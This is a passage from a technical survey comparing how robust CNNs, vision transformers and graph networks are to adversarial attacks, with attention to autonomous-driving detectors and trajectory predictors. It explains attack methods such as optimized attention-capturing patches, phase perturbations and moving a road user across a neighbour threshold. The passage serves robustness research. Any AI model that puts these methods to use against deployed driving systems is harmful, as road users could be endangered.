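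In a graph network, the effect of an altered message depends on how the network aggregates messages. With a mean over four neighbours, only a quarter of the change to one message reaches the result, though an attacker can still send an extreme message. With a maximum, one outlier can set the result. The messages 1, 2, 3 and 2 have a maximum of 3, and changing the last one to 50 raises the maximum to 50. VectorNet takes such a maximum within each polyline, so one altered vector could in principle determine every feature of a lane or a track.

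Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025) compared aggregation by mean and by maximum in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks*. They trained small networks to recognize 3D shapes from sets of points, then added one outlier to each test shape. Accuracy fell by 2.0 percentage points with the mean and by 20.1 with the maximum. When they instead added random noise to every word vector in a set of film reviews, accuracy fell more with the mean (13.6 points) than with the maximum (4.8). Which one is safer therefore depends on what the attacker can change. They didn't optimize either change against the network, so a real attack could do more damage.

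These differences are less clear-cut in complete detectors. DETR3D, PETR and BEVFormer apply attention to features from a deep CNN, in which one pixel can already affect a region hundreds of pixels wide. BEVFormer's deformable attention also computes its weights from the query alone, so an altered image feature can't raise its own weight in that layer, although it can change the query and therefore the weights in the next layer. The softmax example applies more directly to PETR, which compares queries with keys.

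### Limits on how much a layer can amplify a change

Reach describes which outputs can change. The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ limits how much they can change. It is the smallest $K$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le K \, \|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. In a CNN, each convolution is a linear map with a fixed maximum gain, and the usual functions between the layers don't amplify anything. Multiplying the gains of all the layers therefore gives an upper limit on $K$ that holds for any image.

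Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention has no such limit if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Their proof uses a token whose vector is zero. All its scores are zero, so its output is the plain average of the values. If the token moves slightly away from zero, its scores start to differ, and they differ faster the more spread out the other tokens are. In the simplest case, with one number per token and all learned weights set to 1, the output changes at a rate of

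$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_i} = \operatorname{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_n) + \frac{1}{n}$$

For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, this rate is 67, so moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 0.67. For the tokens 0, 100 and −100, the rate is about 6,667, and it keeps growing as the tokens spread further apart. The theorem concerns how steeply the output can change. The output itself stays between the smallest and largest values because it is a weighted average of them.

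Real transformers keep their tokens within a limited range by normalizing them. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) showed that for $n$ tokens of length at most $R$,

$$K \le \sqrt{3}\,\|V\| \sqrt{\|A\|^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n}$$

where $V$ is the value matrix and $A$ combines the query and key matrices. The bound grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$. If VectorNet applied attention to all 795 vectors of an average scene instead of to 76 polylines, the bound would be about 3.2 times as large, other things being equal.

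The square root arises because most tokens can attend almost entirely to one token, as in the softmax example. Any change to that token then appears in most of the outputs, and $n$ copies of a change of size $\delta$ have a combined length of $\sqrt{n}\,\delta$.

Normalization has a weak point of its own. It divides each token by the standard deviation of its entries, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that the gain of this step grows without limit as that deviation approaches zero. (Implementations usually add a small constant to the divisor, which caps the gain at a high value.)

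Designers can also change attention itself. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance and made queries and keys share one matrix, which gives a finite bound on amplification for a fixed number of tokens. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) shows that attention can't amplify a change if its queries, keys and values have unit norm and its output is divided by three. For standard attention, the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives finite bounds only on restricted sets of inputs.

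### Why the bounds don't rank trained networks

The bound for CNNs is always finite, but that doesn't show they are safer, because the bound can be very large. If each of twenty layers can double a change, the bound is about one million. The network reaches it only if every layer amplifies the same change as much as it can, and Kim and colleagues describe the CNN bound as "not necessarily tight".

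The worst case for attention may also be far from the inputs a network receives in practice. Castin and colleagues measured the local Lipschitz constant, which is the steepness around one input, for the attention layers of BERT, a language model, on passages from *Alice in Wonderland*. It grew roughly with $n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. With 16 times as many tokens it roughly doubled, whereas it quadrupled on inputs built to make it large. Typical inputs are not a safe guide either, because an attacker looks for bad ones, though only within the perturbation budget around a real scene.

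How steep attention is around a given input depends on how it distributes its weights. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* that if $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest weights, the softmax amplifies a change in its scores by at most

$$p_1 (1 - p_1 + p_2)$$

The spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian, which limits how much a small change in attention scores can change the attention weights, is 0.25 with four equal weights. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when two tokens have weights of 0.5 each, and falls to about 0.03 when one token has a weight of 0.98. An attacker who wants to break up a strong, correct focus therefore starts where PGD has little gradient to follow. This could make a transformer look robust against PGD when a different attack would succeed.

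Yudin and colleagues also trained vision transformers to keep this quantity low. The whole network became considerably smoother, as measured by its local Lipschitz constant. But its accuracy on a dataset of small photographs rose only from 2.1% to 3.6% under AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks.

One reason is that errors also depend on the margin $m$, the lead of the correct answer over its closest rival. If the margin can change at a rate of at most $K$, no perturbation shorter than $m/K$ can reverse the lead. Suppose network A has $K = 10$ and a margin of 4, while network B has $K = 2$ and a margin of 0.5. A is guaranteed safe up to a distance of 0.4 and B only up to 0.25, even though A's $K$ is five times as large. Theorems about layers don't provide the margin, which comes from training.

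These bounds mostly measure changes by Euclidean length. An attacker who can change each of the 4.3 million colour values in a nuScenes image by up to $\varepsilon$ can produce a total change of length up to about $2{,}080\,\varepsilon$, so even a modest $K$ guarantees very little.

### Attention as a smoothing filter

Other arguments favour transformers, including one based on frequencies. A low-pass filter weakens a signal's high frequencies (its rapid differences) relative to its low frequencies (its broad trends). *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves that a softmax attention matrix is a low-pass filter however the network computes the scores. The weights are positive and add up to one, so each output is a weighted average. If two tokens have the values 1 and −1, and each gives itself a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3, the outputs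 are 0.4 and −0.4, and the difference between them shrinks from 2 to 0.8. An adversarial perturbation made of rapid differences should shrink in the same way.

However, the theorem is about differences between tokens, and pixel noise also varies within a token. A vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels turns 768 colour values into one token before attention starts. Noise inside the patch changes the entries of that token, and attention doesn't average over those entries.

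The attacker can also influence the smoothing weights. If every token gives 98% of its weight to the attacked token, the outputs are smoothed so strongly that they are nearly identical, and all of them are pulled towards the attacker's value.

A single layer may not smooth much. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) splits the attention matrix into a part that averages all tokens equally and a remainder that carries the differences between them. If each token in the example gave itself a weight of 0.99, 98% of the difference would remain. The transformer layer then adds the old vector back, which restores the original difference.

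*Learning Advanced Self-Attention for Linear Transformers in the Singular Value Domain* (2025) derives the same property from the graph view of self-attention. By that reasoning, a graph network that averages over neighbours is also a smoothing filter and should be about as well protected as a transformer.

In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021), Benz, Ham and colleagues tested trained networks on images with either the high or the low frequencies removed. CNNs lost accuracy faster than vision transformers without the high frequencies, and transformers lost the most without the low ones. The researchers suggest this helps explain why CNNs did worse in their attack tests, since fragile features tend to be high-frequency.

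The MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with fully connected layers, complicates this explanation. It relied on much the same frequencies as the CNNs, but its robustness was generally between theirs and the transformers'. The networks also differed in training data, and Benz and colleagues say it was nearly impossible to rule out factors other than architecture. A white-box attacker isn't limited to high frequencies either, so if a transformer relies on broad shapes, PGD can alter them. Relying on low frequencies might help more against perturbations transferred from a CNN.

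### Shift invariance and fragile CNNs

A CNN that applies the same filters everywhere and then averages over all positions is shift invariant, meaning that its output stays the same when the image shifts. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that this property can make a network fragile. Their main example has two images, a white dot and a black dot, each on a grey background. Let grey be 0, white 1 and black −1, and let each image have $d$ pixels.

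A linear classifier that can use position only has to look at the pixel with the dot, and the attacker has to change that pixel by 1 to reach the boundary between the classes. A shift-invariant linear classifier has to weight all pixels equally, so all it can use is their sum. The sum for the white dot is 1, and the attacker can bring it to zero by subtracting $1/d$ from every pixel. The length of this change is

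$$\sqrt{d \cdot \frac{1}{d^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is 1/224, and no pixel changes by more than 1/50,176. Singla and colleagues proved a similar result for an infinitely wide two-layer CNN that averages over all positions.

The proof is sound, but its premise fits driving networks poorly. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that modern CNNs are not fully shift-invariant, because of how they treat image edges and skip positions. Detectors are even less shift-invariant, because a pedestrian's position is part of their answer and can't be averaged away. Invariance also doesn't always discard useful information. QCNet's relative coordinates are shift-invariant, but they keep every distance between elements, so the dot example gives no reason to expect QCNet to be fragile.

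Benz and colleagues tried a similar test with a vertical and a horizontal stripe. They trained three small networks of similar size and looked for the shortest change that fooled each:

| Network | Shortest change found by attack 1 | Shortest change found by attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 12.6 | 17.4 |
| Fully connected network | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Vision transformer | 27.8 | 60.0 |

The perturbation for the CNN had stripes all over the image, while the one for the fully connected network had a single stripe in the centre. This fits the idea that a CNN responds to a stripe wherever it appears. Benz and colleagues call the link "vague", and two training images are too few to establish it firmly. The transformer's large lead under the second attack is misleading, because the first attack fooled it with a change less than half as large. Under the first attack, the transformer was only slightly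 harder to fool than a network with neither convolution nor attention.

### Driving graphs when a road user moves

Much of the research on attacking graph networks uses citation or social networks, where an attacker adds or deletes edges and the budget limits how many. An attacker on the road can change edges only indirectly, by moving or adding nodes. This could mean driving a car in an unusual way, placing an object that perception detects, or tampering with a track. The software then recomputes the edges, often from the distances between nodes.

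As long as the edges stay the same, a small movement changes the inputs only a little. Crossing a distance threshold is different. Suppose a predictor links the car at the junction to every road user within 30 metres and passes on only their speeds. Three neighbours are each travelling at 8 metres per second, and the attacker's car is 30.1 metres away. If it comes 20 centimetres closer, it becomes the fourth neighbour:

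| Aggregation | Before | New neighbour at 16 m/s | New neighbour at a standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Sum | 24 | 40 | 24 |
| Maximum | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Attention, new neighbour's score 5 higher | 8 | 15.8 | 0.2 |
| Attention, new neighbour's score 5 lower | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The jump would be the same if the car had moved 2 millimetres across the threshold. The mean rises by 2 in the first case, which is 10 per metre over 20 centimetres but 1,000 per metre over 2 millimetres. The mapping from positions to output therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, even if every layer of the network has one. Later layers may dampen or enlarge the jump.

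For sets that vary in size, Nikolentzos and Skianis found that the mean, the sum and the maximum each have a finite Lipschitz constant under only one of three measures of the distance between sets. Under one measure, adding an element changes the set by a distance equal to the length of the element's vector, so adding a car with a speed of zero changes it by a distance of zero. If three cars have speeds that sum to 24, adding this stationary car leaves the sum unchanged but lowers the mean from 8 to 6. Some attention functions have no finite Lipschitz constant under any of the three measures.

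An attacker who moves one car can indirectly delete an edge between two others if the model keeps only a fixed number of nearest neighbours, as many do. If a predictor keeps eight and a ninth car moves in closer, the ninth gains an edge and the farthest of the eight, which could be a truck about to brake, loses its own. The attacker can't cut that edge directly, because it depends on the positions of the two vehicles it connects.

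Lane graphs are harder to change because the edges between lanes come from a stored map. But the software still has to decide which lane a car is in. Near a lane line, a shift of a few centimetres could assign the car to a lane that turns left instead of one that goes straight.

Full attention has no thresholds between its input elements, but an earlier step has to select those elements. Wayformer keeps only the road segments closest to the vehicle of interest, and a detector reports an object only if its confidence passes a threshold.

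Designers can remove the jump by giving each message a weight that falls smoothly to zero at the limit. With a weight of $1 - d/30$ for a neighbour $d$ metres away, the fast car at 29.9 metres would add 0.05 to the sum instead of 16. In attention, adding the logarithm of that weight to the score has the same effect. An attacker well inside the 30 metres still has plenty of influence.

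## Controlled comparisons on image and graph benchmarks

There are theoretical reasons to expect either kind of network to be more robust, so researchers have attacked trained networks and counted the errors. Most studies used image classifiers, which output one label per photo and take much less computation to train than a driving model. The usual dataset is ImageNet, which has more than a million photos in 1,000 classes. Some studies also used CIFAR-10, which has much smaller photos in ten classes.

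Several studies from 2021 found vision transformers more robust than CNNs. By the end of that year, a comparison had shown that most of the difference disappeared when the networks were similar in size and training, and other researchers had found attacks that hurt transformers more than CNNs.

### Early results in favour of transformers

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, attacked pretrained networks published by other developers. They used PGD and AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD with two other attacks, one of which only queries the network. The table shows robust accuracy, the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet photos that a network classified correctly under attack. The budget ε is measured on a colour scale from 0 to 1.

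| Network | Type | Accuracy without attack | PGD, ε = 0.001 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.001 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | Transformer | 77.6 | 55.4 | 48.1 | 6.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 | 5.4 |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | Transformer | 76.7 | 63.4 | 59.8 | 26.0 |
| Swin-S | Transformer with local attention | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| ConvNeXt-S | CNN with features borrowed from transformers | 82.7 | 42.4 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
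| ResNet-50 (32x4d) | CNN | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 0.2 |

Under AutoAttack at the smallest budget, ViT-S/16 was 35 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50. That budget lets the attacker change each colour value by only about a quarter of a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so saving the altered photo in an ordinary image file would round the change away. At a budget of 0.01, or about two and a half steps, AutoAttack reduced every network's accuracy to 0.1% or less.

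The table also shows large differences among transformers. Swin-S beat ResNet-50 by 12 points under PGD but lost to it by 5 under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. Training also mattered a great deal. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. A ViT-B/16 trained this way, without pretraining on a larger dataset, scored 20 points higher under AutoAttack than the standard version.

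ViT-S/16 has about twice as many parameters as ResNet-50, and its developers had pretrained it on 14 million other photos. To check whether pretraining explained ViT-S/16's lead, Shao and colleagues tested two CNNs pretrained on even larger datasets. These scored only 6.5% and 8.1% under AutoAttack, so pretraining is an unlikely explanation. The networks differed in other ways, such as how their developers had varied the training images. Shao and colleagues defend comparing networks with different training recipes by arguing that a single recipe could favour some of them.

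They also compared provable guarantees, using randomized smoothing with an extra network in front of each classifier to remove the added noise. For changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5, they could certify the correct label for 39.7% of photos with ViT-S/16 and 26.8% with ResNet-50. Changing every colour value by just 0.0013 reaches that length. However, the noise remover worked better for the transformer. At the same noise level, ViT-S/16 classified 64.8% of photos correctly and ResNet-50 47.8%, so much of the gap in guarantees may reflect how well each network handles random noise.

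Benz and colleagues found a similar pattern in their tests of published networks. When PGD could change each pixel value by at most 0.3 on a 255-point scale, it fooled ViT-B/16 on 63.6% of photos and ResNet-50 on 86.3%. When the limit was 1, it fooled them on 97.5% and 99.5%. The transformer's advantage was larger against an attacker who could see only the network's final label. Fooling it then took changes with an average length of 3.98, compared with 1.74 for ResNet-50.

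Neither transformers nor CNNs had a lead at larger perturbation budgets. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) ran six white-box attacks on vision transformers, ResNets and Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are CNNs with the same kind of large-scale pretraining as the transformers. The perturbation budget was 0.062 on ImageNet, about 16 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, and 0.031 on CIFAR-10. Two of the attacks, including a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, reduced every network's accuracy to 0% on both datasets.

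Under FGSM, in contrast, the largest BiT model kept an accuracy of 60.9% on ImageNet, ahead of ViT-L/16 with 27.9% and ResNet-50 with 11.8%. PGD brought all three to zero. From FGSM alone, one could have concluded that BiT, a CNN, was by far the most robust. The stronger attacks at this budget give no ranking of the networks, but they show that the lead at budgets below one colour step doesn't protect against an attacker who can change colours by a few steps.

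### Attacks made on one network and tried on another

An attacker who can't see a car's network may craft an adversarial example on a public one. Benz and colleagues measured how well such examples transfer, using a budget of 16 steps:

| Made on | Tried on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | 81.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | 17.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | 31.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | 84.7% |

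Adversarial examples transferred much better within a model family than between families, and better from transformers to CNNs than from CNNs to transformers. Mahmood and colleagues found the same asymmetry on ImageNet, where ViT-L/16 misclassified 11.8% of the examples made on a BiT model, while that BiT model misclassified 34.3% of the examples made on ViT-L/16.

Mahmood and colleagues also found generally low transfer between BiT models and ordinary ResNets, which are both convolutional, so attention may not explain the low transfer between CNNs and transformers. On ImageNet, attacks made on one BiT model fooled another of a different size only 25% to 28% of the time. Differences in training and normalization can evidently reduce transfer as well. A maker who switches from a CNN to a transformer may gain some protection against attacks made on public CNNs, at least until attackers start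 using public transformers.

### Networks of matched size and training

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier studies had compared networks that differed in size and training. They compared DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, with ResNet-50, a CNN with 25 million. They trained both only on ImageNet, for 100 passes, and the two reached almost the same accuracy, 76.8% and 76.9%.

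Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. This gap of about 4 points is far smaller than the 35 points between ViT-S/16 and ResNet-50 in Shao and colleagues' tests. The two networks were still trained differently. Only DeiT-S learned from heavily altered images, and the two used different optimizers (the rules for updating the weights) and different schedules for shrinking the updates over time. With a budget of 4/255, the accuracy of both networks fell to zero.

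Bai and colleagues then used adversarial training with that budget of 4 steps. To save computation, they generated each training example with a single PGD step. ResNet-50 reached a robust accuracy of 26.4% under AutoAttack and DeiT-S reached 35.5%, which again looked like a win for the transformer. But the two networks also used different activation functions, which transform individual values between the larger operations:

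$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x), \qquad \text{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

Here, $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. ReLU, the usual choice in CNNs, has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, and earlier research had found that this kink weakens adversarial training. Transformers usually use GELU, which is smooth. When Bai and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU in ResNet-50, its robust accuracy rose to 35.5%, within 0.01 points of DeiT-S's.

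This is strong evidence that the 9-point gap did not come from attention. An activation function is part of a network's design, but a CNN can use GELU as easily as a transformer can. Researchers who compared the standard versions of both networks would have attributed to attention an effect that came from a much smaller component.

The two networks were still not trained identically, because each needed its own recipe. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's optimizer and became unstable with the transformer's strong image alterations. DeiT-S also failed at first, with a robust accuracy of about 4% against a short PGD attack, until Bai and colleagues introduced the image alterations gradually. When DeiT-S was trained with the CNN's recipe, its robust accuracy against a 100-step PGD attack fell by 8.4 points. These results partly support Shao and colleagues' objection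 to using one recipe for all networks. The experiment shows that a CNN of this size can match a transformer, though different recipes might have improved either further.

Bai and colleagues also tested a patch attack that covers up to 10% of the photo with patterns from a fixed collection of textures. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept an accuracy of 47.7% and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. The researchers suspected that the difference came from CutMix, a training method that pastes a piece of one photo into another and so exposes the network to foreign patches. Only DeiT-S had been trained with it. ResNet-50 reached 49.1% with CutMix alone and 48.6% with all three of the image alterations from DeiT-S's training, so the gap again came from training rather than architecture.

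### An advantage on unfamiliar images

Transformers kept their lead on images that had not been attacked but differed from the training data. Bai and colleagues used three test sets. ImageNet-A contains difficult real photos, such as those with fog or partly hidden objects. ImageNet-C adds disturbances such as blur and noise. Stylized-ImageNet removes the normal textures but keeps the overall shapes.

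| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C error score (lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

Better training closed between a third and about half of each gap. Bai and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 to copy the outputs of DeiT-S, and it reached only 5.2% accuracy on ImageNet-A. When they instead trained DeiT-S to copy ResNet-50, it reached 10.9%. The transformer kept its advantage even with a CNN as its teacher, which suggests that the advantage comes from the architecture.

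The lead shrank with longer training and a larger CNN. After 300 passes through the data, DeiT-S scored 19.2% on ImageNet-A, while ResNet-101, with twice as many parameters, scored 17.6%. Achieving a similar score with half the parameters is still an advantage, especially in a car with limited computing power. However, the matched attack tests show that this advantage in natural robustness doesn't carry over to adversarial examples.

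### Patches that capture attention

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) optimized every pixel of a patch with full knowledge of the network and aligned the patch with one of the transformer's tokens, whereas the texture patches used by Bai and colleagues were not designed with attention in mind. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 tokens, so one such patch covers 0.5% of it. Gu and colleagues trained DeiT and ResNet models of similar size with the same settings.

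They measured the fooling rate, the percentage of photos that a network misclassified among those both networks had originally classified correctly:

| Change to the photo | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 adversarial patch | 30.6 | 61.5 |
| 2 adversarial patches | 59.3 | 95.4 |
| 4 adversarial patches | 87.2 | 100 |
| 96 patches with blur, noise or similar | 18.2 | 7.4 |
| All 196 patches with blur, noise or similar | 49.8 | 38.9 |

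The same transformer, DeiT, was more vulnerable than the CNN to adversarial patches but less vulnerable to patches with natural damage. Visualizations of its attention suggest this is because DeiT largely ignored the naturally damaged patches, while adversarial patches drew its attention away from the object.

Results for two other networks support this explanation. The MLP-Mixer, which also divides a photo into patches but has no attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4% with one patch, about the same as ResNet-50. Swin, whose attention covers only a local window in each layer, was about as robust as the CNNs. The weakness therefore seems to come from letting every token attend to every other, which not all transformers do. BEVDet's largest version uses Swin to extract image features, so results for DeiT may not apply to it.

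Gu and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect by dividing all attention scores by a number $T$ greater than 1 before the softmax. In the earlier example of four tokens, the one with a score 5 higher than the others received 98% of the weight. With $T = 2$, it receives

$$\frac{e^{2.5}}{e^{2.5} + 3} = \frac{12.2}{15.2} \approx 0.80$$

This made DeiT more robust to patches and hardly affected its ordinary accuracy, which is further evidence that attention was involved.

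A real patch won't line up with a token. When Gu and colleagues placed patches of the same size at random positions, the fooling rate for DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still above ResNet-50's. But they optimized each patch for its position. When they moved a finished patch by a single pixel, it fooled DeiT-S in only 0.3% of cases, and finished patches hardly worked on other photos or other networks. Seen from a moving car, a patch on a sign changes position and size in every frame. An attacker would therefore have to optimize the patch over many positions, as Brown and colleagues did with their toaster patch, and the reported fooling rates don't show how well that would work.

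### A loss aimed at the attention scores

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, argue that ordinary PGD underestimates this weakness. When an attack changes the tokens slightly, the output of an attention layer changes in two ways:

$$\delta o_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\delta v_j + \sum_j \delta w_{ij}\,v_j$$

The first sum is the effect of changing the values while the attention weights stay constant, and the second is the effect of changing the weights. In the vision transformers that Lovisotto and colleagues measured, the second effect was typically about twenty times smaller, because the softmax responds very little when one token already dominates. PGD therefore mostly changes the values, even if a larger change to the weights would do far more damage.

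Their attack, called Attention-Fool, therefore works on the scores before the softmax. If $k_a$ is the key of the token under the patch, the attack increases

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{q_i \cdot k_a}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

which is the average score that this key receives from all $n$ queries. The attack applies this loss in several layers and attention heads at once.

Lovisotto and colleagues tested whether a single key could score highly with every query, even though the queries differ, in a simplified attention layer with random inputs. The attacker had to change one token so that at least 95% of the queries placed at least 99% of their weight on it. A smaller change was enough when the query and key matrices amplified their inputs more, when the vectors had more entries, and when the average input was far from zero. In that last case, the queries form one cluster and the keys another,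 so moving one key towards the queries makes it the best match for nearly all of them.

Trained transformers seem to meet these conditions. In the first layer of ViT-B, training increased the largest amplification factor of the combined query and key matrices from 0.8 to 61, and in DeiT-B it rose to 175. With a patch covering 0.5% of the photo, Attention-Fool reduced ViT's robust accuracy on ImageNet to as low as 0%. It also cut the mAP of the object detector DETR to less than 3% on MS COCO, a dataset of everyday photos. DETR's image features come from a CNN, so a convolutional backbone didn't prevent the attack.

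The DETR result is the most relevant to driving, because DETR3D and PETR descend from DETR. It applies more directly to PETR, because DETR3D doesn't compare its queries with image keys. Lovisotto and colleagues, like Gu and colleagues, assumed full knowledge of the network and a fixed patch position, so their figures describe the worst case for those conditions.

These studies don't contradict Bai and colleagues' result for patches. A texture from a fixed collection rarely matches the queries, but an attacker can optimize a patch to match them. CutMix helps a network ignore foreign objects, but an attacker with full knowledge of the network can search for one that still affects its output.

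### Perturbations of an image's phase

PGD and FGSM change pixels and tend to produce fine noise, which may partly explain the transformers' early lead. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, tested whether a different kind of change would reverse the ranking.

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a magnitude $M$ (its strength) and a phase $\phi$ (its position). The phase attack leaves the magnitudes alone and adds an optimized change $\delta$ to the phases:

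$$x_{\text{adv}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(M\, e^{i(\phi + \delta)}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. This shifts patterns slightly instead of adding noise on top. To compare it fairly with changes to magnitudes or pixels, the researchers measured how much each attack degraded the image, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio. A value of 40 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 2.5 colour steps per pixel, and higher values mean smaller changes.

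Changing pixels was the most effective attack on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, while changing phases was the most effective on ViT-B, ViT-L and Swin-B. At strengths where the attacks usually succeeded, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel changes but more vulnerable to changes in phase or magnitude. For very small changes, above roughly 45 to 50 decibels, the two groups differed less under the phase and magnitude attacks, and the ResNets were more vulnerable to pixel changes.

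DeiT-S was an exception and behaved more like a ResNet, which Kim, Kim and Lee attribute to its having been trained to copy a CNN. A version trained without the CNN teacher was more vulnerable to phase changes, like the other transformers. The study used ready-made networks with different training data, so it can't isolate the effect of architecture as cleanly as Bai and colleagues' experiment. It does show that a test using only pixel changes can favour transformers. In *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models*, Vatsa, Jain and Singh (2024) make a broader version of this criticism and point out that most comparisons used attacks designed for CNNs.

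### Larger networks with adversarial training

DeiT-S and ResNet-50 are small by current standards, and ResNet-50 dates from 2015. In 2023, Singh, Croce and Hein compared newer designs by adversarially training vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, on ImageNet. Both designs normally start by cutting the image into separate patches. Replacing this step with a few overlapping convolutions was one of the most useful changes, and it made both designs more robust.

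With that change, ConvNeXt was the most robust to the kind of perturbation used in training, across a range of network sizes. The vision transformer was the most robust to other kinds. The better choice therefore depends on whether a developer can predict the attack.

Liu and colleagues also trained a large Swin transformer and a large ConvNeXt adversarially in 2023. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, both had a robust accuracy of just under 60% at a budget of 4 steps, about one point apart. Bai and colleagues' networks had reached 35.5% at the same budget. Larger networks, more data and better training thus raised robust accuracy by more than 20 points, while choosing between attention and convolution changed it by about one point.

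### Attacks on citation graphs

A standard task in research on graph networks is to predict a scientific paper's subject from its words and its links in a citation graph, where each node is a paper and each edge a citation. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann showed in 2018 that a few well-chosen changes to such a graph could make a network misclassify a particular paper. Their attack, Nettack, adds or removes edges and changes words, while keeping the graph's overall statistics similar so that the changes are hard to notice.

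In the main tests, the attacker could make as many changes as the target paper had links, plus two. A paper with two links within its own field could gain four links to papers in another field, so two thirds of its neighbours would be from the wrong field. On a graph of machine learning papers, a standard graph convolutional network classified about 90% of the targeted papers correctly before the attack and almost none afterwards. The attack was much weaker when the attacker could alter only other papers and not the target itself.

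Many defences followed. Some delete suspicious edges, such as those between papers with few words in common, and others change how the network combines messages. In 2022, Mujkanovic and colleagues tested seven popular defences and found that their developers had mostly used attacks that ignored the defence. An attacker who knows that the network deletes edges between dissimilar papers can add edges between papers that share enough words. Against attacks adapted to each defence, most of the seven were no better or only slightly better than an undefended network.

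Graph transformers add attention between all nodes and describe each node's place in the graph with positional information, such as its distance to other nodes. These distances change in jumps when an edge appears, which makes the gradients an attack needs hard to compute and could give a false impression of robustness. Foth and colleagues built smooth approximations to address this, first in 2024 and then for five graph transformers in 2025. They found that these networks could be extremely fragile despite attention between all nodes, although adversarial training with the new attacks helped considerably.

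### From citations to traffic

None of these graph experiments includes a CNN, because a citation graph has no grid for a filter to slide over. They show that message passing can fail badly under attack, but not how its robustness compares with that of convolution.

The attacker's options also differ. An attack on a citation graph can link any two papers and often happens before training, so the network learns from the altered graph. An attack on a traffic scene usually targets a network that is already trained, and a car can't jump across a junction to gain a more useful neighbour. The traffic attack is also closer to the weaker version of Nettack, because the attacker often controls one road user and wants a wrong prediction for another.

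Some defences for citation graphs have no obvious equivalent in traffic. Papers that cite each other usually share a subject, so a defence can treat a link between very different papers as suspicious. In a driving scene, the nodes for a pedestrian, a bus and a lane can look very different and still be relevant to each other, so deleting links between dissimilar nodes could remove the pedestrian from the prediction. A fooling rate on citation graphs also can't be converted into an error on the road, because a subject label is either right or wrong, while a predicted path can be off by 10 centimetres or 10 metres.

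## Attack experiments on 3D detectors and map builders

An attacker can make a 3D detector miss a pedestrian, invent one or put a real one in the wrong place.

Two studies from 2023 measured such failures on nuScenes, and their results seem at first to conflict on which designs withstand attack best. Zhu and colleagues attacked seven detectors, five that use only cameras and two that add lidar. Xie and colleagues attacked seventeen versions of seven camera-based designs. Since 2025, researchers have also attacked the networks that draw maps from camera images.

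### Noise and blur

Before attacking the detectors, Zhu and colleagues tested them on images degraded by twelve ordinary disturbances. The table shows mAP for three of these disturbances and the mean over all twelve.

| Detector | Type | Clean | Random noise | Defocus blur | Brightness change | Mean of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | CNN | 29.8 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 15.1 | 8.2 |
| BEVDet | CNN | 29.2 | 3.3 | 12.8 | 21.1 | 13.6 |
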